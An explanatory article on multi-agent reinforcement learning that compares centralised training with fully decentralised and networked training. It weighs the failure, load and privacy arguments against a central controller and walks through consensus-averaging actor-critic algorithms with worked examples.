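# Centralised and fully decentralised training in multi-agent reinforcement learning: failure, scaling and privacy

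## How do several agents learn together, and what does a central controller do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several learning programs, or agents, in one shared environment. The agents might steer a team of robots, switch a city's traffic signals or balance the load on a power grid. Much of the field's difficulty arises because each agent's score depends on what the others do.

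In most current methods, the agents are trained by a *central controller*, a program that gathers data from all of them during training and computes their updates. Critics say the controller is a single point of failure, limits the number of agents and puts private data at risk, and they propose training agents without one.

### Three robots and three landmarks

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) includes a test task that can illustrate the basic terms. Three robots share a flat surface with three landmarks. The robots must spread out until every landmark has a robot on it, and they lose points when they collide.

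The *state* is the complete description of the situation at one moment, including the position of every robot and landmark and how fast each robot is moving. An *observation* is the part of the state that one robot receives. In the original task, a robot observes the relative positions of the other robots and the landmarks, but a robot with a short-range camera would observe less. An *action* is what a robot does in one time step, such as a push to the left. After each step, the robots receive a *reward*, a number that in this task is shared by the whole team and rises as the robot nearest each landmark gets closer to it. A robot's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the robot observes.

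A move that pays now can cost the team later, so the agents aim for a high *return*: the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. Nobody knows the return in advance. A *critic* is a learned estimate of it, which the training program uses to judge and improve a policy. Critics come in two kinds. One estimates $V(s)$, the return to expect from state $s$ under the current policy. The other estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The difference between them is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation:

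$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Suppose robot 1 stands between two uncovered landmarks, and its policy picks "left" or "right" with probability ½ each. Going left leads to an average return of 10, and going right leads to 4. The situation is then worth 7, so the advantage of left is +3 and the advantage of right is −3. In practice, the program estimates the advantage from one step of experience as $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. If the robot goes left, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state worth 10, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the estimate is 1 + 9 − 7 = 3. The program then makes "left" more probable, with a step proportional to 3, and raises the critic's estimate of 7. Methods built on this loop are called *actor-critic* methods, where the actor is the policy.

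### Why the other learners are a problem

The simplest way to train three robots is *independent learning*, which runs that loop once per robot and has each robot treat the other two as part of its environment. Its weakness is that a robot's best action can change as the others learn, even if its own observation stays the same. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right landmark, and the team earns 1 if they choose different landmarks and 0 if they choose the same one. While robot 2 goes left with probability 0.2, the team's expected reward is 0.8 if robot 1 goes left. Once robot 2 has learned to go left with probability 0.7, that reward falls to 0.3, and robot 1 does better by going right.

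The best policy for one agent changes whenever the others' policies do, which Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) call the moving-target problem in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. This breaks an assumption behind most single-agent algorithms, that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome probabilities. It also causes trouble for the many algorithms that learn repeatedly from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, because robot 1's old records show its teammate following a policy it no longer uses.

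Lowe and colleagues noticed that the problem disappears once the record includes everybody's actions. For any policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$,

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_N, \pi_1,\dots,\pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

In the two-robot game, the record "robot 1 left, robot 2 right, reward 1" stays true whatever either robot learns afterwards. This is the main technical argument for pooling data, which requires a program with access to all the agents' actions.

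A second argument concerns noise. Suppose $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and receive a reward only when all of them choose 1. A single trial then carries any signal with probability $0.5^N$, which is about one in a thousand for ten agents. Lowe and colleagues state a result of this form for a reward paid whenever all the choices match, but the true gradient of that reward is zero when both choices are equally likely, so the all-ones version is the safer illustration. In a team, an agent may also earn a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls such rewards spurious, since the agent cannot trace them to their cause.

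Independent learning does not have to fail. Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent agents that adjust their policies by gradient steps converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions, provided they all update at the same time on data from the same episodes. Independent agents that learn tables of $Q$ values have no comparable guarantee.

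### Who computes, and who acts

The remedies differ in what they centralise. Training can be treated separately from acting because a policy takes only observations as input, and only the algorithm that adjusts the policy uses the reward.

| Regime | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised control | The controller pools all data and learns one joint policy | The controller picks every agent's action |
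| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | The controller pools all data and updates each agent's policy | Each agent acts on its own observations |
| Networked training | Each agent computes its own updates from its own data and its neighbours' messages | Each agent acts for itself, in some methods with further messages |
| Independent learning | Each agent computes its own updates from its own data | Each agent acts on its own observations |

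The last two rows together make up *fully decentralised training*, which is training with no central controller.

Fully centralised control treats the team as one large agent. In principle no other approach can do better, because every choice can draw on all the information. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five moves, three robots have 125 joint moves and ten have almost ten million. Sunehag and colleagues also found a "lazy agent" problem in teams of two. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's unskilled exploration lowers the team's reward, so the joint learner settles on a policy in which the second agent does little.

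Centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) is by far the most popular regime. It usually assumes that agents train in a simulator where all information is readily available, then act in a world where it is not. According to Amato, CTDE has never been formally defined. Amato interprets it broadly, as learning with any information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act. This makes the boundary between CTDE and fully decentralised training blurry. For example, in some methods the agents agree on random seeds so that each replays the same time steps from its own memory, and Amato would accept either label for those methods.

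Researchers use "decentralised" and "distributed" in different ways. Amato keeps "decentralised training" for agents that exchange nothing, and would call methods with messages "distributed" or "networked" even if their inventors called them "fully decentralised". Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, use "decentralized" and "distributed" interchangeably for methods with messages. Distributed Q-learning, an algorithm from 2000, involves no messages. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use "distributed training systems" to mean training runs spread over tens of thousands of processor cores, which may be fully centralised. A claim that "decentralised" agents do well can therefore refer to any row of the table except the first.

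### What reaches the controller in three standard designs

Of the three designs that set the pattern for CTDE, two appeared in June 2017 and the third in March 2021. Researchers have since moved on from the first two, but the data flows they established are still the common ones.

**MADDPG** (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues. Every agent $i$ has a policy that uses only its own observation $o_i$, and next to it a critic $Q_i(o_1,\dots,o_N,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ that takes in the observations and actions of the whole team. One step of training with the three robots runs like this. Each robot acts, with some random noise added so that it explores. The controller writes one record into a replay buffer: three observations, three actions, three rewards and the three observations that followed. It then draws a batch of old records and, for robot 1,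 computes the target

$$y = r_1 + \gamma\, Q_1'(o_1',o_2',o_3',a_1',a_2',a_3'),$$

where each $a_k'$ is the action that a slightly outdated copy of robot $k$'s policy would take at its new observation, and $Q_1'$ is a similarly outdated copy of the critic. (The outdated copies keep the target from jumping about.) The controller moves the critic towards $y$, works out which small change in robot 1's action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts robot 1's policy in that direction. Then it does the same for robots 2 and 3. Since each robot has a critic and a reward of its own, the method also works for agents with conflicting goals.

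The controller holds every agent's observations, actions, rewards and policy. In the original experiments, the buffer could hold a million entries. Lowe and colleagues did not think that requiring access to the policies was very restrictive, because that information is often available in simulation. They also offered a variant in which each agent estimates the others' policies instead, but each agent still needs the others' observations and actions to fit its estimates.

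**VDN** (value-decomposition networks), the method of Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind, pools less. It assumes a single team reward and approximates the joint value as a plain sum of per-agent values:

$$Q(h_1,\dots,h_N,a_1,\dots,a_N) \approx \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is agent $i$'s own history of observations and actions. Say the robots' values for the moves they just made are 2, 3 and 1, which sum to 6. The team earns 1, and the robots' best values at the next step are 2.5, 3 and 2, which sum to 7.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 1 + 6.75 = 7.75. The sum was 1.75 too low, and training pushes all three values up. No robot ever receives a reward of its own; the division of credit emerges from many such corrections. After training each robot picks the action with its own highest value, and because the total is a sum, these separate choices also maximise the total.

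The correction depends on the agents only through their sums, so a controller could in principle work with two numbers per agent for each remembered step, plus the reward, and send back the error. People don't normally build it that way. In Amato's pseudocode, the replay buffer stores the joint actions and observations, as in MADDPG. The sum limits what VDN can represent. In the two-robot game, the payoffs for the two matching choices add up to 0 and those for the two differing choices add up to 2, but any sum of separate values would make these totals equal. Amato notes that VDN can still lead to the right choice when its sum gets the payoffs wrong. For example, if robot 1's values favour left and robot 2's favour right, the robots split up and earn 1. Later methods replaced the plain sum with more flexible combinations, and VDN now serves mostly as a baseline.

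**MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), from Yu and colleagues, is the most recent of the three and remains in wide use. Its critic estimates $V(s)$, the value of the situation, and takes no actions as input. Where the agents are interchangeable, as the three robots are, all of them share one policy network and one critic. The actions still reach the controller, because the policy update needs the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For an action with ratio $\rho$ and estimated advantage $A$, the update maximises

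$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. Take robot 1's "left", with its advantage of +3. If its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula credits only 1.1 × 3 = 3.3 instead of 3.9, so pushing the probability any higher gains nothing in this round. The limit keeps each policy from changing abruptly. Yu and colleagues suspect that this matters more in teams, since one agent's abrupt change is another agent's moving target. MAPPO has no long-lived replay buffer: the controller collects a fresh batch, reuses it for a handful of passes and collects again.

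The designer chooses what $s$ contains, and Yu and colleagues compared the options on maps from the combat game StarCraft. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially on maps with many agents, because the input became so long. A global state supplied by the game did better but left out details such as which actions an agent could take. Adding the agent's own observation to that global state worked well. The global state comes from the simulator and may include information that the agents lack even when they pool their observations. The simulator for the landmark task provides no global state, so Yu and colleagues used the joined observations there.

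IPPO (independent PPO) is a version of MAPPO in which the critic takes only the agent's own observation as input. The name is slightly misleading, because in the usual implementation the agents still share one network, and some program has to gather all their data to train it. Amato therefore counts IPPO with shared parameters as a form of CTDE, which is correct by the definitions above.

### Averaging without a centre

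Networked training keeps some of the benefit of pooled information without collecting the data in one place. The agents are points in a *communication graph*, which has a link between each pair that can exchange messages. Linked agents are *neighbours*. Zhang and colleagues let the links change over time, as they would among moving robots. In their standard model, each agent $i$ has a private reward $R^i$, and the team tries to maximise the average $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R^i$, which no agent can compute alone. Only the rewards are private. Every agent sees the state, which is a much more generous assumption than the short-range camera.

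The basic tool is *consensus averaging*. Each agent repeatedly replaces its number by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j(t).$$

The table of weights $W$ is the *mixing matrix*, and $W_{ij}$ is zero unless $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same agent. For example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are on a line and hold private rewards of 9, 0 and 3. Agent 2 can communicate with both others, but agents 1 and 3 cannot communicate directly. Agents 1 and 3 each give weight 2/3 to themselves and 1/3 to agent 2, and agent 2 gives 1/3 to each of the three.

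| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.89 | 4 | 3.11 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first round, agent 1 computes ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 0 = 6. Agent 3's reward doesn't affect agent 1's estimate until the second round, when it arrives as part of agent 2's value of 4. From the first round on, the end agents' distance from 4 shrinks by a third each round. It takes 15 rounds to bring every agent within 0.01 of the true average, whereas a controller would need to collect the rewards once and broadcast the average once.

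The limit is the true average only because $W$ is doubly stochastic, meaning that its rows and columns each sum to 1. The row condition makes every update an average, and the column condition keeps the total at 12 in every round. If each agent instead weighted itself and its neighbours equally, so that the end agents used ½ and ½, the three would still agree, but on 24/7, about 3.43, because agent 2 has more neighbours and would therefore have more influence. The graph must also be connected. If the link between agents 2 and 3 fails permanently and the weights are adjusted accordingly, agents 1 and 2 settle on 4.5 and agent 3 stays at 3. Zhang and colleagues' method allows links to come and go, and requires the column condition only on average over time.

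Agents can use the same averaging rule for quantities other than rewards. In the learning methods that Zhang and colleagues review, each agent typically keeps its own copy of a critic, corrects it with its private reward, and then averages the critic's parameters with its neighbours'.

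## What is the case against a central controller, and when does it apply?

Consensus averaging is slower than having a controller compute the average, so anyone who proposes it needs a reason to give up the controller. The three usual arguments against a controller concern failure, load and privacy. These arguments typically take up a paragraph of a paper's introduction, and the experiments mostly measure something else.

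### How the argument developed

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) makes an early case against a central controller that receives every agent's reward and chooses every agent's action. It argues that such a controller may not exist in sensor networks and transport systems, or may be costly to install. Where there is one, it has to exchange messages with every agent, and the growing traffic may make the team harder to enlarge and less robust to malicious attacks. The paper describes its own algorithms as scalable, efficient in communication and robust to attack, because distributed algorithms over networks generally have these advantages. Its simulations, with 20 agents in one set and 10 in the other, compared returns and learning speed with those of centralised versions, but did not include an attack or count messages.

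The controller in that argument runs the team as well as training it. Li and He (2020), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned the argument against CTDE, where the controller only trains. They make all three charges:

- The controller is unavoidable, so the whole framework is vulnerable to "single point failure and cyber-attack".
- Training every policy in one place may consume massive computing and communication resources.
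- Access to other agents' observations, rewards or policies may leak private information. Li and He consider this more important than the other two, and mention recommendation systems and online commerce as examples.

Their experiments measured returns in simulated teams of 3 to 12 agents. Performance held up in the larger teams, and they read this as evidence that their method can handle large problems. This is only indirect evidence on the objection about load, because returns don't measure how much computing or messaging the method used. On privacy, they argue in three sentences that the likelihood ratios their agents exchange contain no private information, but they did not test this by trying to extract any.

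Later authors repeat the case with new examples. Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, call the controller a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and credit earlier papers for the point. They write that if one server coordinated all of a smart city's autonomous vehicles and crashed, the entire road network would stop working. Unlike the others, they also ran experiments with failed updates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, apply all three objections to teams of language models that take roles such as solver and verifier. They add that one authority may not be entitled to see everything when the agents belong to different devices, organisations or trust domains. Their main results are safety and accuracy scores. The "compromised" agent in their tests is a team member without safety training,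 so those tests provide little evidence about an attack on the trainer.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) gives three further arguments against central control. CTDE trains agents with information they will lack in use, so they may generalise poorly without it. Retraining can take substantial resources when teammates are added or dropped. Off-road robots or search-and-rescue teams may have only short-range, unreliable radio, which makes it impossible to gather the global information.

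### The charges, premise by premise

**Failure and attack**

1. One program computes every agent's updates.
2. That program can crash, or an attacker can take it over.
3. Nothing else can do its work in the meantime.
4. The team suffers while learning is stopped or corrupted.

Therefore, a single fault can harm the whole team.

Zhang and colleagues, Li and He, and Chen and colleagues all assert that a central controller is a single point of failure. By definition, one program computes the updates, and programs do crash. Whether anything else can take over is an engineering choice, since an operator can keep a standby copy of the controller. The harm from an interruption also depends on what the server does. Benjamin and Abate's road network stops only if the server steers the vehicles. If each vehicle carries its own policy, a crash of the training server stops the vehicles from improving,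 but they can still drive.

An attack differs from a crash because someone who secretly alters the updates can plant bad behaviour in every policy at once, and that behaviour remains after the controller is switched off. It would be better to treat "single point of failure" and "single point of attack" as separate objections, although they usually appear together in the literature.

**Load**

1. Every agent sends its data to the controller, which computes every update.
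2. The controller's work and traffic therefore grow with the team.
3. Beyond some point, its operator cannot add capacity at an acceptable cost.
4. A network of peers could train the same team at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, large teams should train without a controller.

The first two premises are sound for CTDE as people usually build it. The other two need numbers that the introductions don't supply. A single "controller" can be a data centre with thousands of processors. Peers also have to compute and communicate, and their total work may exceed the controller's even if no single peer is overloaded.

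The exponential growth of joint actions, which critics sometimes cite against a central controller, affects fully centralised control much more than CTDE. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied this problem in inspection and maintenance, with one agent for each component of a deteriorating system. They limited their systems to four components so that they could still compute a near-optimal central policy for comparison. Where the system needed all four components to work, the multi-agent methods did 0.3% worse on average than that policy. Where any one working component was enough, coordination was harder and the average loss was 10.3%. These averages mix CTDE with fully decentralised training, so they mainly reflect the loss from letting agents act separately and don't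 isolate the effect of removing the controller from training.

**Privacy**

1. The controller needs the agents' observations, actions, rewards or policies.
2. An agent's owner wants to keep some of these from whoever runs the controller.
3. The messages in networked training would reveal less.

Therefore, the owner should prefer networked training.

How much data a central controller needs depends on the design. MADDPG pools nearly everything, while VDN could in principle work with far less. Whether the data's owner needs to keep it private depends on the application. The weakest part of the privacy argument is the claim that messages between neighbours reveal less, because its supporters argue from what information the algorithm requires. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that their updates preserve privacy because agents need no information about each other's reward functions or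 policies. But an agent might still be able to infer a neighbour's reward from the messages, and only an attempted inference attack can settle whether it can.

**Mismatch**

Shaik and colleagues also argue that agents should train with only the information they will have in use, because policies shaped by extra information do worse without it. They compared their networked method with several CTDE methods on StarCraft, simulated football and simulated robot bodies, and report that it matched or beat them. However, their agents also exchange messages while acting, whereas the CTDE agents act on local information. The comparison therefore can't separate the harm done by mismatched training from the benefit of communication.

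Although CTDE policies never take the extra information as input, theory partly supports the case against centralised training. According to Amato, actor-critic methods with centralised and decentralised critics are theoretically the same under mild assumptions, and in experiments the centralised ones often perform similarly and sometimes worse. Amato calls critics that take in the simulator's state instead of the agents' histories "fundamentally unsound" when agents see only part of the situation, and says they can often hurt performance.

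A central controller can also avoid much of the mismatch between the information agents receive in training and in use. *MAST* (2025) describes a team whose members share information over a network that may break into separate groups. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 can reach each other, and so can agents 4, 5 and 6, but no link joins the two groups. The training program processes all six at once, which saves computing, and applies a mask that stops each group from using the other's information. Each agent learns from roughly what it would receive in use, although the program doesn't account for communication delays.

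### The reply from simulation

The main reply to the critics is that CTDE training typically happens in a simulator, where it does no harm. One party usually owns the simulator and everything in it.

If the controller crashes during training in a simulator, no real robot stops moving, and the owner restarts the controller and loses the work done since the last saved copy. Privacy is hardly at stake either, because the simulator generated the observations and rewards, and its owner also runs the controller. Once the agents are at work, they no longer depend on a controller. Li and He's experiments fit this description because their data came from a simulated world of moving particles. Their method may well be useful in the field, but a controller would have done little harm in the setting they tested.

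This reply is strong against the crash and privacy objections but weaker against the rest. A simulator removes slow radio links, but training a thousand simulated agents still takes a lot of computing. An intruder could still tamper with the policies before their release. The simulator may itself contain secrets if its owner built it from real people's records. Training in a simulator also doesn't help if the simulator is a poor copy of the world.

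### What brings the charges back

Benjamin and Abate argue that for large systems, such as robot swarms or traffic, it may be infeasible to find good policies by analysis or simulation. The agents then have to learn while deployed, from a single continuous run that cannot be reset. A controller crash matters more in this setting, because the agents keep their outdated policies while conditions change. Messages to the controller also have to travel over real links. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) presents algorithms for the same kind of learning in cooperative teams. It supports them with proofs and numerical experiments, and leaves more realistic environments to future work.

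Agents that learn in the field can still use a central controller if they have fast, reliable links and a common owner, because they can then pool their data. In Benjamin and Abate's centralised version, one agent estimates the values and sends the resulting policy to all the others during the same continuing run. Amato writes that decentralised training is required when no centralised training phase is available, but this assumes that agents in the field cannot pool their data.

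Privacy becomes a serious concern when the data belong to several parties and none of them wants another to run the controller. Chen and colleagues identify this condition in their remark about organisations and trust domains. Separate ownership alone doesn't meet it, because the owners might all trust a regulator or a hired operator to run the controller. Separate owners also create a problem for networked training, because a company that won't trust a rival with the controller has reason to doubt the rival's messages as well.

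A critic like MADDPG's has a fixed number of inputs, so when a fourth robot joins a team of three, someone has to rebuild the critic and train it again. This problem comes from the critic's design. A critic that takes in an average over however many agents are present could stay in use, with or without a controller. The objection to a central controller is strongest when membership changes faster than the controller can retrain the team.

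Shaik and colleagues point out that wireless networks trade range against speed and delay. A robot behind a hill may therefore reach a neighbour 50 metres away but not a distant base station. Networked training suits this situation if the neighbours form a chain. Shaik and colleagues assume that such a chain connects any two agents, but this assumption fails if the team splits into groups that cannot reach each other.

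### Three cases

Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, list logistics among the main transport uses of multi-agent learning. Suppose a company owns 200 identical robots and runs them in its own building. It can train them in a simulator, and it owns all the data. It can rent more computing power if it needs it, and install another transmitter if the radio signal is poor in one aisle.

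Donatus and colleagues also list the gap between simulation and reality among the obstacles to deployment, so the company may want to continue training on the warehouse floor. This strengthens the objection about crashes only slightly, because the robots can keep using their existing policies while the controller is down. A break-in is more worrying because one altered update could reach all 200 robots, so the company would do well to check new policies before releasing them. Overall, the case against the controller is weak in this warehouse.

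**Vehicles from several makers.** *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes vehicles that exchange data with each other, with roadside equipment and with the cloud, and notes that researchers often treat such systems as networks without a central controller. Suppose that cars from five competing makers are approaching a junction. The set of cars changes every few seconds, some links are poor, and no maker wants to give its driving records and policies to a rival. In theory, this case meets three of the four conditions.

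It is less clear whether driving meets the other condition, learning on the running system. Hua and colleagues name robustness and safety as the primary concern, which is hard to reconcile with trial and error among real cars. Each maker could instead train its own cars centrally in a simulator, alongside simulated cars from other makers, and release fixed policies. The controller would then never see another maker's data. However, Hua and colleagues report a lack of simulators that model traffic and other road users accurately. The case for networked training therefore depends on whether the simulated cars are good enough, and on whether anyone would allow real cars to keep learning on the road.

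**Energy users with private demand.** Zhang and colleagues mention load management in energy networks as a use of their framework. For example, households could learn when to charge their cars and run their heating so that they don't all draw power at once. A household's demand can reveal when people are at home, and its reward reflects how much they value comfort. The grid company might train the policies in a simulator, but a realistic simulator would probably need demand records from real homes. Data ownership is therefore a problem from the start, and the privacy objection to a central controller is stronger here than in either of the other cases.

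The proposed remedies may not protect a household's privacy, because networked training can remove the grid company's role and still expose the household's information to its neighbours. In Zhang and colleagues' model, only the rewards are private, so every household would see the others' actions, and their demand too if the state includes it. Li and He's agents keep their observations private, but each has to know which actions all the others took in the previous round of training. An action such as "charge the car now" is part of the information the household wanted to hide.

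### Charges, conditions and evidence

| Charge | When it applies | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A crash stops the team's learning | The team learns on the running system, needs frequent updates and has no standby controller | Crash the controller in one team and some of the peers in another, then compare lost return and recovery time. Include a controller with a standby. |
| One break-in corrupts every policy | An intruder can alter data or updates, in the field or in a simulator | Give an attacker equal resources against a defended controller and a defended network, and compare the damage to the policies. |
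| The controller cannot carry the load | The team outgrows the computing its operator can afford, or the links to the controller are slow | Measure computing time, memory and traffic needed to reach the same return as the team grows, both in total and on the busiest machine. |
| The controller exposes private data | Agents have different owners, who share no trusted operator | Try to reconstruct observations, actions and rewards from what the controller receives, and from what neighbours receive. |
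| Training doesn't match use | Agents lose information after training, or the team changes faster than it can retrain | Train the same policies with and without the extra information, allow the same messages in use, and test them in changed teams. |

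## How can agents learn by averaging value estimates with their neighbours?

Without a central controller, each agent sees only its own reward but must still judge whether an action was good for the team. Zhang and colleagues proposed two algorithms in 2018 in which agents make this judgement by averaging their critics with those of their neighbours. Several later methods for networked training are variations on these algorithms.

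### The team's goal, and one agent's part in it

Let $r^i_{t+1}$ be the reward that agent $i$ receives for step $t$. The team tries to maximise its long-run average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r^i_{t+1},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of all $N$ policies and $\theta^i$ for those of agent $i$. There is no discount factor here, so a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. The plain sum of future rewards would be infinite, so $Q$ adds up how far the team's mean reward $\bar r$ departs from its long-run average:

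$$Q(s,a) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_{t+1} - J(\theta) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\big].$$

If the joint action $a$ leads to team rewards of 6 and 5, and then to the usual 4 at every later step, its value is (6 − 4) + (5 − 4) = 3.

This goal can require sacrifices. For example, a change counts as progress if agent 1 loses five points and agents 2 and 3 gain three points each. That is easier to accept when one company owns all the robots than when the agents belong to competing car makers.

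To improve $J$, an agent has to know which way to adjust its own parameters. The policy gradient theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives the direction:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log \pi^i(s,a^i)\cdot A^i(s,a)\big],$$

$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(s,b)\,Q(s,b,a^{-i}).$$

Here $a^{-i}$ means the actions of every agent except $i$. The first factor is the change in $\theta^i$ that makes the chosen action more likely, and agent $i$ can compute it from its own policy. The second factor is a version of the advantage. It measures how much better the team does with this action than with agent $i$'s average action, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

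The theorem rests on two facts. First, the agents choose independently once they have seen the state, so the probability of a joint action is a product and its logarithm is a sum. Only one term of that sum contains $\theta^i$, so agent $i$ doesn't need to know the others' policies. Second, the probabilities of agent $i$'s actions always add up to 1, so subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on its action leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The agents can therefore use the advantage in place of the raw $Q$.

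What agent $i$ still lacks is $Q$ itself, because $Q$ depends on everybody's rewards. The agents use their messages to estimate it.

### The first algorithm, step by step

Each agent keeps its policy parameters $\theta^i$, its critic parameters $\omega^i$ and a running average $\mu^i$ of its own reward. All the critics must have the same form, because averaging their parameters makes sense only if each parameter plays the same role in every critic. One round goes as follows.

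1. Agent $i$ observes the new state $s'$ and its own reward $r^i$, and moves $\mu^i$ a little towards $r^i$. It picks its next action and sees the next actions of all the others, which together make up $a'$.
2. It computes its temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's old estimate and what one more step of experience suggests. The calculation uses the value of $\mu^i$ from before this round:
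$$\delta^i = r^i - \mu^i + Q(s',a';\omega^i) - Q(s,a;\omega^i).$$
3. It corrects its critic with a step size $\beta_\omega$:
$$\tilde\omega^i = \omega^i + \beta_\omega\,\delta^i\,\nabla_\omega Q(s,a;\omega^i).$$
4. It computes $A^i$ from the critic as it stood before that correction, and adds $\beta_\theta\, A^i\, \nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(s,a^i)$ to its policy parameters.
5. It sends $\tilde\omega^i$ to its neighbours.
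6. It replaces its critic by a weighted average of the corrected critics, $\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\tilde\omega^j$.

Neither the reward nor the policy leaves the agent.

For example, suppose three agents run pumping stations along a pipeline, and each can exchange messages only with the station next to it. At every step a station either runs its pump or idles. The critic has a single parameter and values a joint action at $\omega$ times the number of pumps running. All three critics start at $\omega = 1$. Stations 1 and 2 run their pumps while station 3 idles, so the estimate is 2. At the next step only one pump runs, so the next estimate is 1. With $\beta_\omega = 0.1$, the critics change like this:

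| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Running average of own reward | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal-difference error | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic after own correction | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Critic after averaging | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Station 1's error, for instance, is 9 − 4 + 1 − 2 = 4, and its correction is 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. Station 2 earned nothing, which on its own would lower its critic to 0.6, but after one exchange of messages its critic is 1.2, higher than its starting value.

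The last column shows why the method works. A controller with access to all three rewards would compute an error of 4 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and move a single critic from 1 to 1.2. The mean of the three critics also moves from 1 to 1.2. This match is exact because the critic is linear in its parameter, and it would be only approximate with neural networks. A single exchange of messages can move one critic away from the mean, as happens to station 3, but repeated averaging brings all three to the mean.

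The weights in the last step are the same thirds and two-thirds as in the earlier example of three agents on a line. They are called Metropolis weights. Two neighbours give each other a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each agent keeps the remainder for itself. A station needs to know only how many neighbours it has and how many each of those neighbours has.

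The policies change more slowly. In this example, each station runs its pump with probability 0.5. Station 1 ran its pump, and the joint action is worth 2. It would have been worth 1 if station 1 had idled, so the average over the station's two choices is 1.5 and its advantage is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If a single parameter sets the probability through a logistic curve, a policy step size of 0.04 raises station 1's probability of running from 0.5 to 0.5025. Station 3 idled and has an advantage of −0.5, which makes idling less likely, so its probability of running also rises to 0.5025.

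### The second algorithm adds a model of the team's reward

The first algorithm can't finish a round until every agent has seen everyone's next action. Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm avoids that wait by using a critic $V(s;v)$ that depends only on the state. The quantity $r + V(s') - V(s)$, minus the long-run average reward, estimates the advantage of the action just taken. Here $r$ must be the team's mean reward, but agent $i$ observes only its own.

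The agents therefore also learn a model $\bar R(s,a;\lambda)$ of the team's mean reward. Each agent adjusts its copy of the model towards its private reward and then averages the model's parameters with its neighbours. This works because the number with the smallest total squared distance from several rewards is their mean. For rewards of 9, 0 and 3, that number is 4. Agent $i$ then improves its policy with

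$$\tilde\delta^i = \bar R(s,a;\lambda^i) - \mu^i + V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i).$$

Each agent still corrects its critic with its private reward, and averaging turns these private estimates into a team estimate. Neighbours now average their critics, reward models and running average rewards. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, this meant sending 16 numbers per message instead of 10. The second algorithm doesn't need the next joint action, but its reward model still takes the current one as input.

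### Why the critic must learn faster than the policy

A critic estimates the value of the current policies. If the policies changed as quickly as the critics, each critic would be estimating the value of policies that the agents no longer followed, and the advantages computed from it would push the policies in the wrong direction. To prevent this, the policy step size shrinks faster than the critic step size, so that the ratio $\beta_\theta/\beta_\omega$ tends to zero. The policies then hardly change while the critics learn, so each policy update uses critics that have effectively settled.

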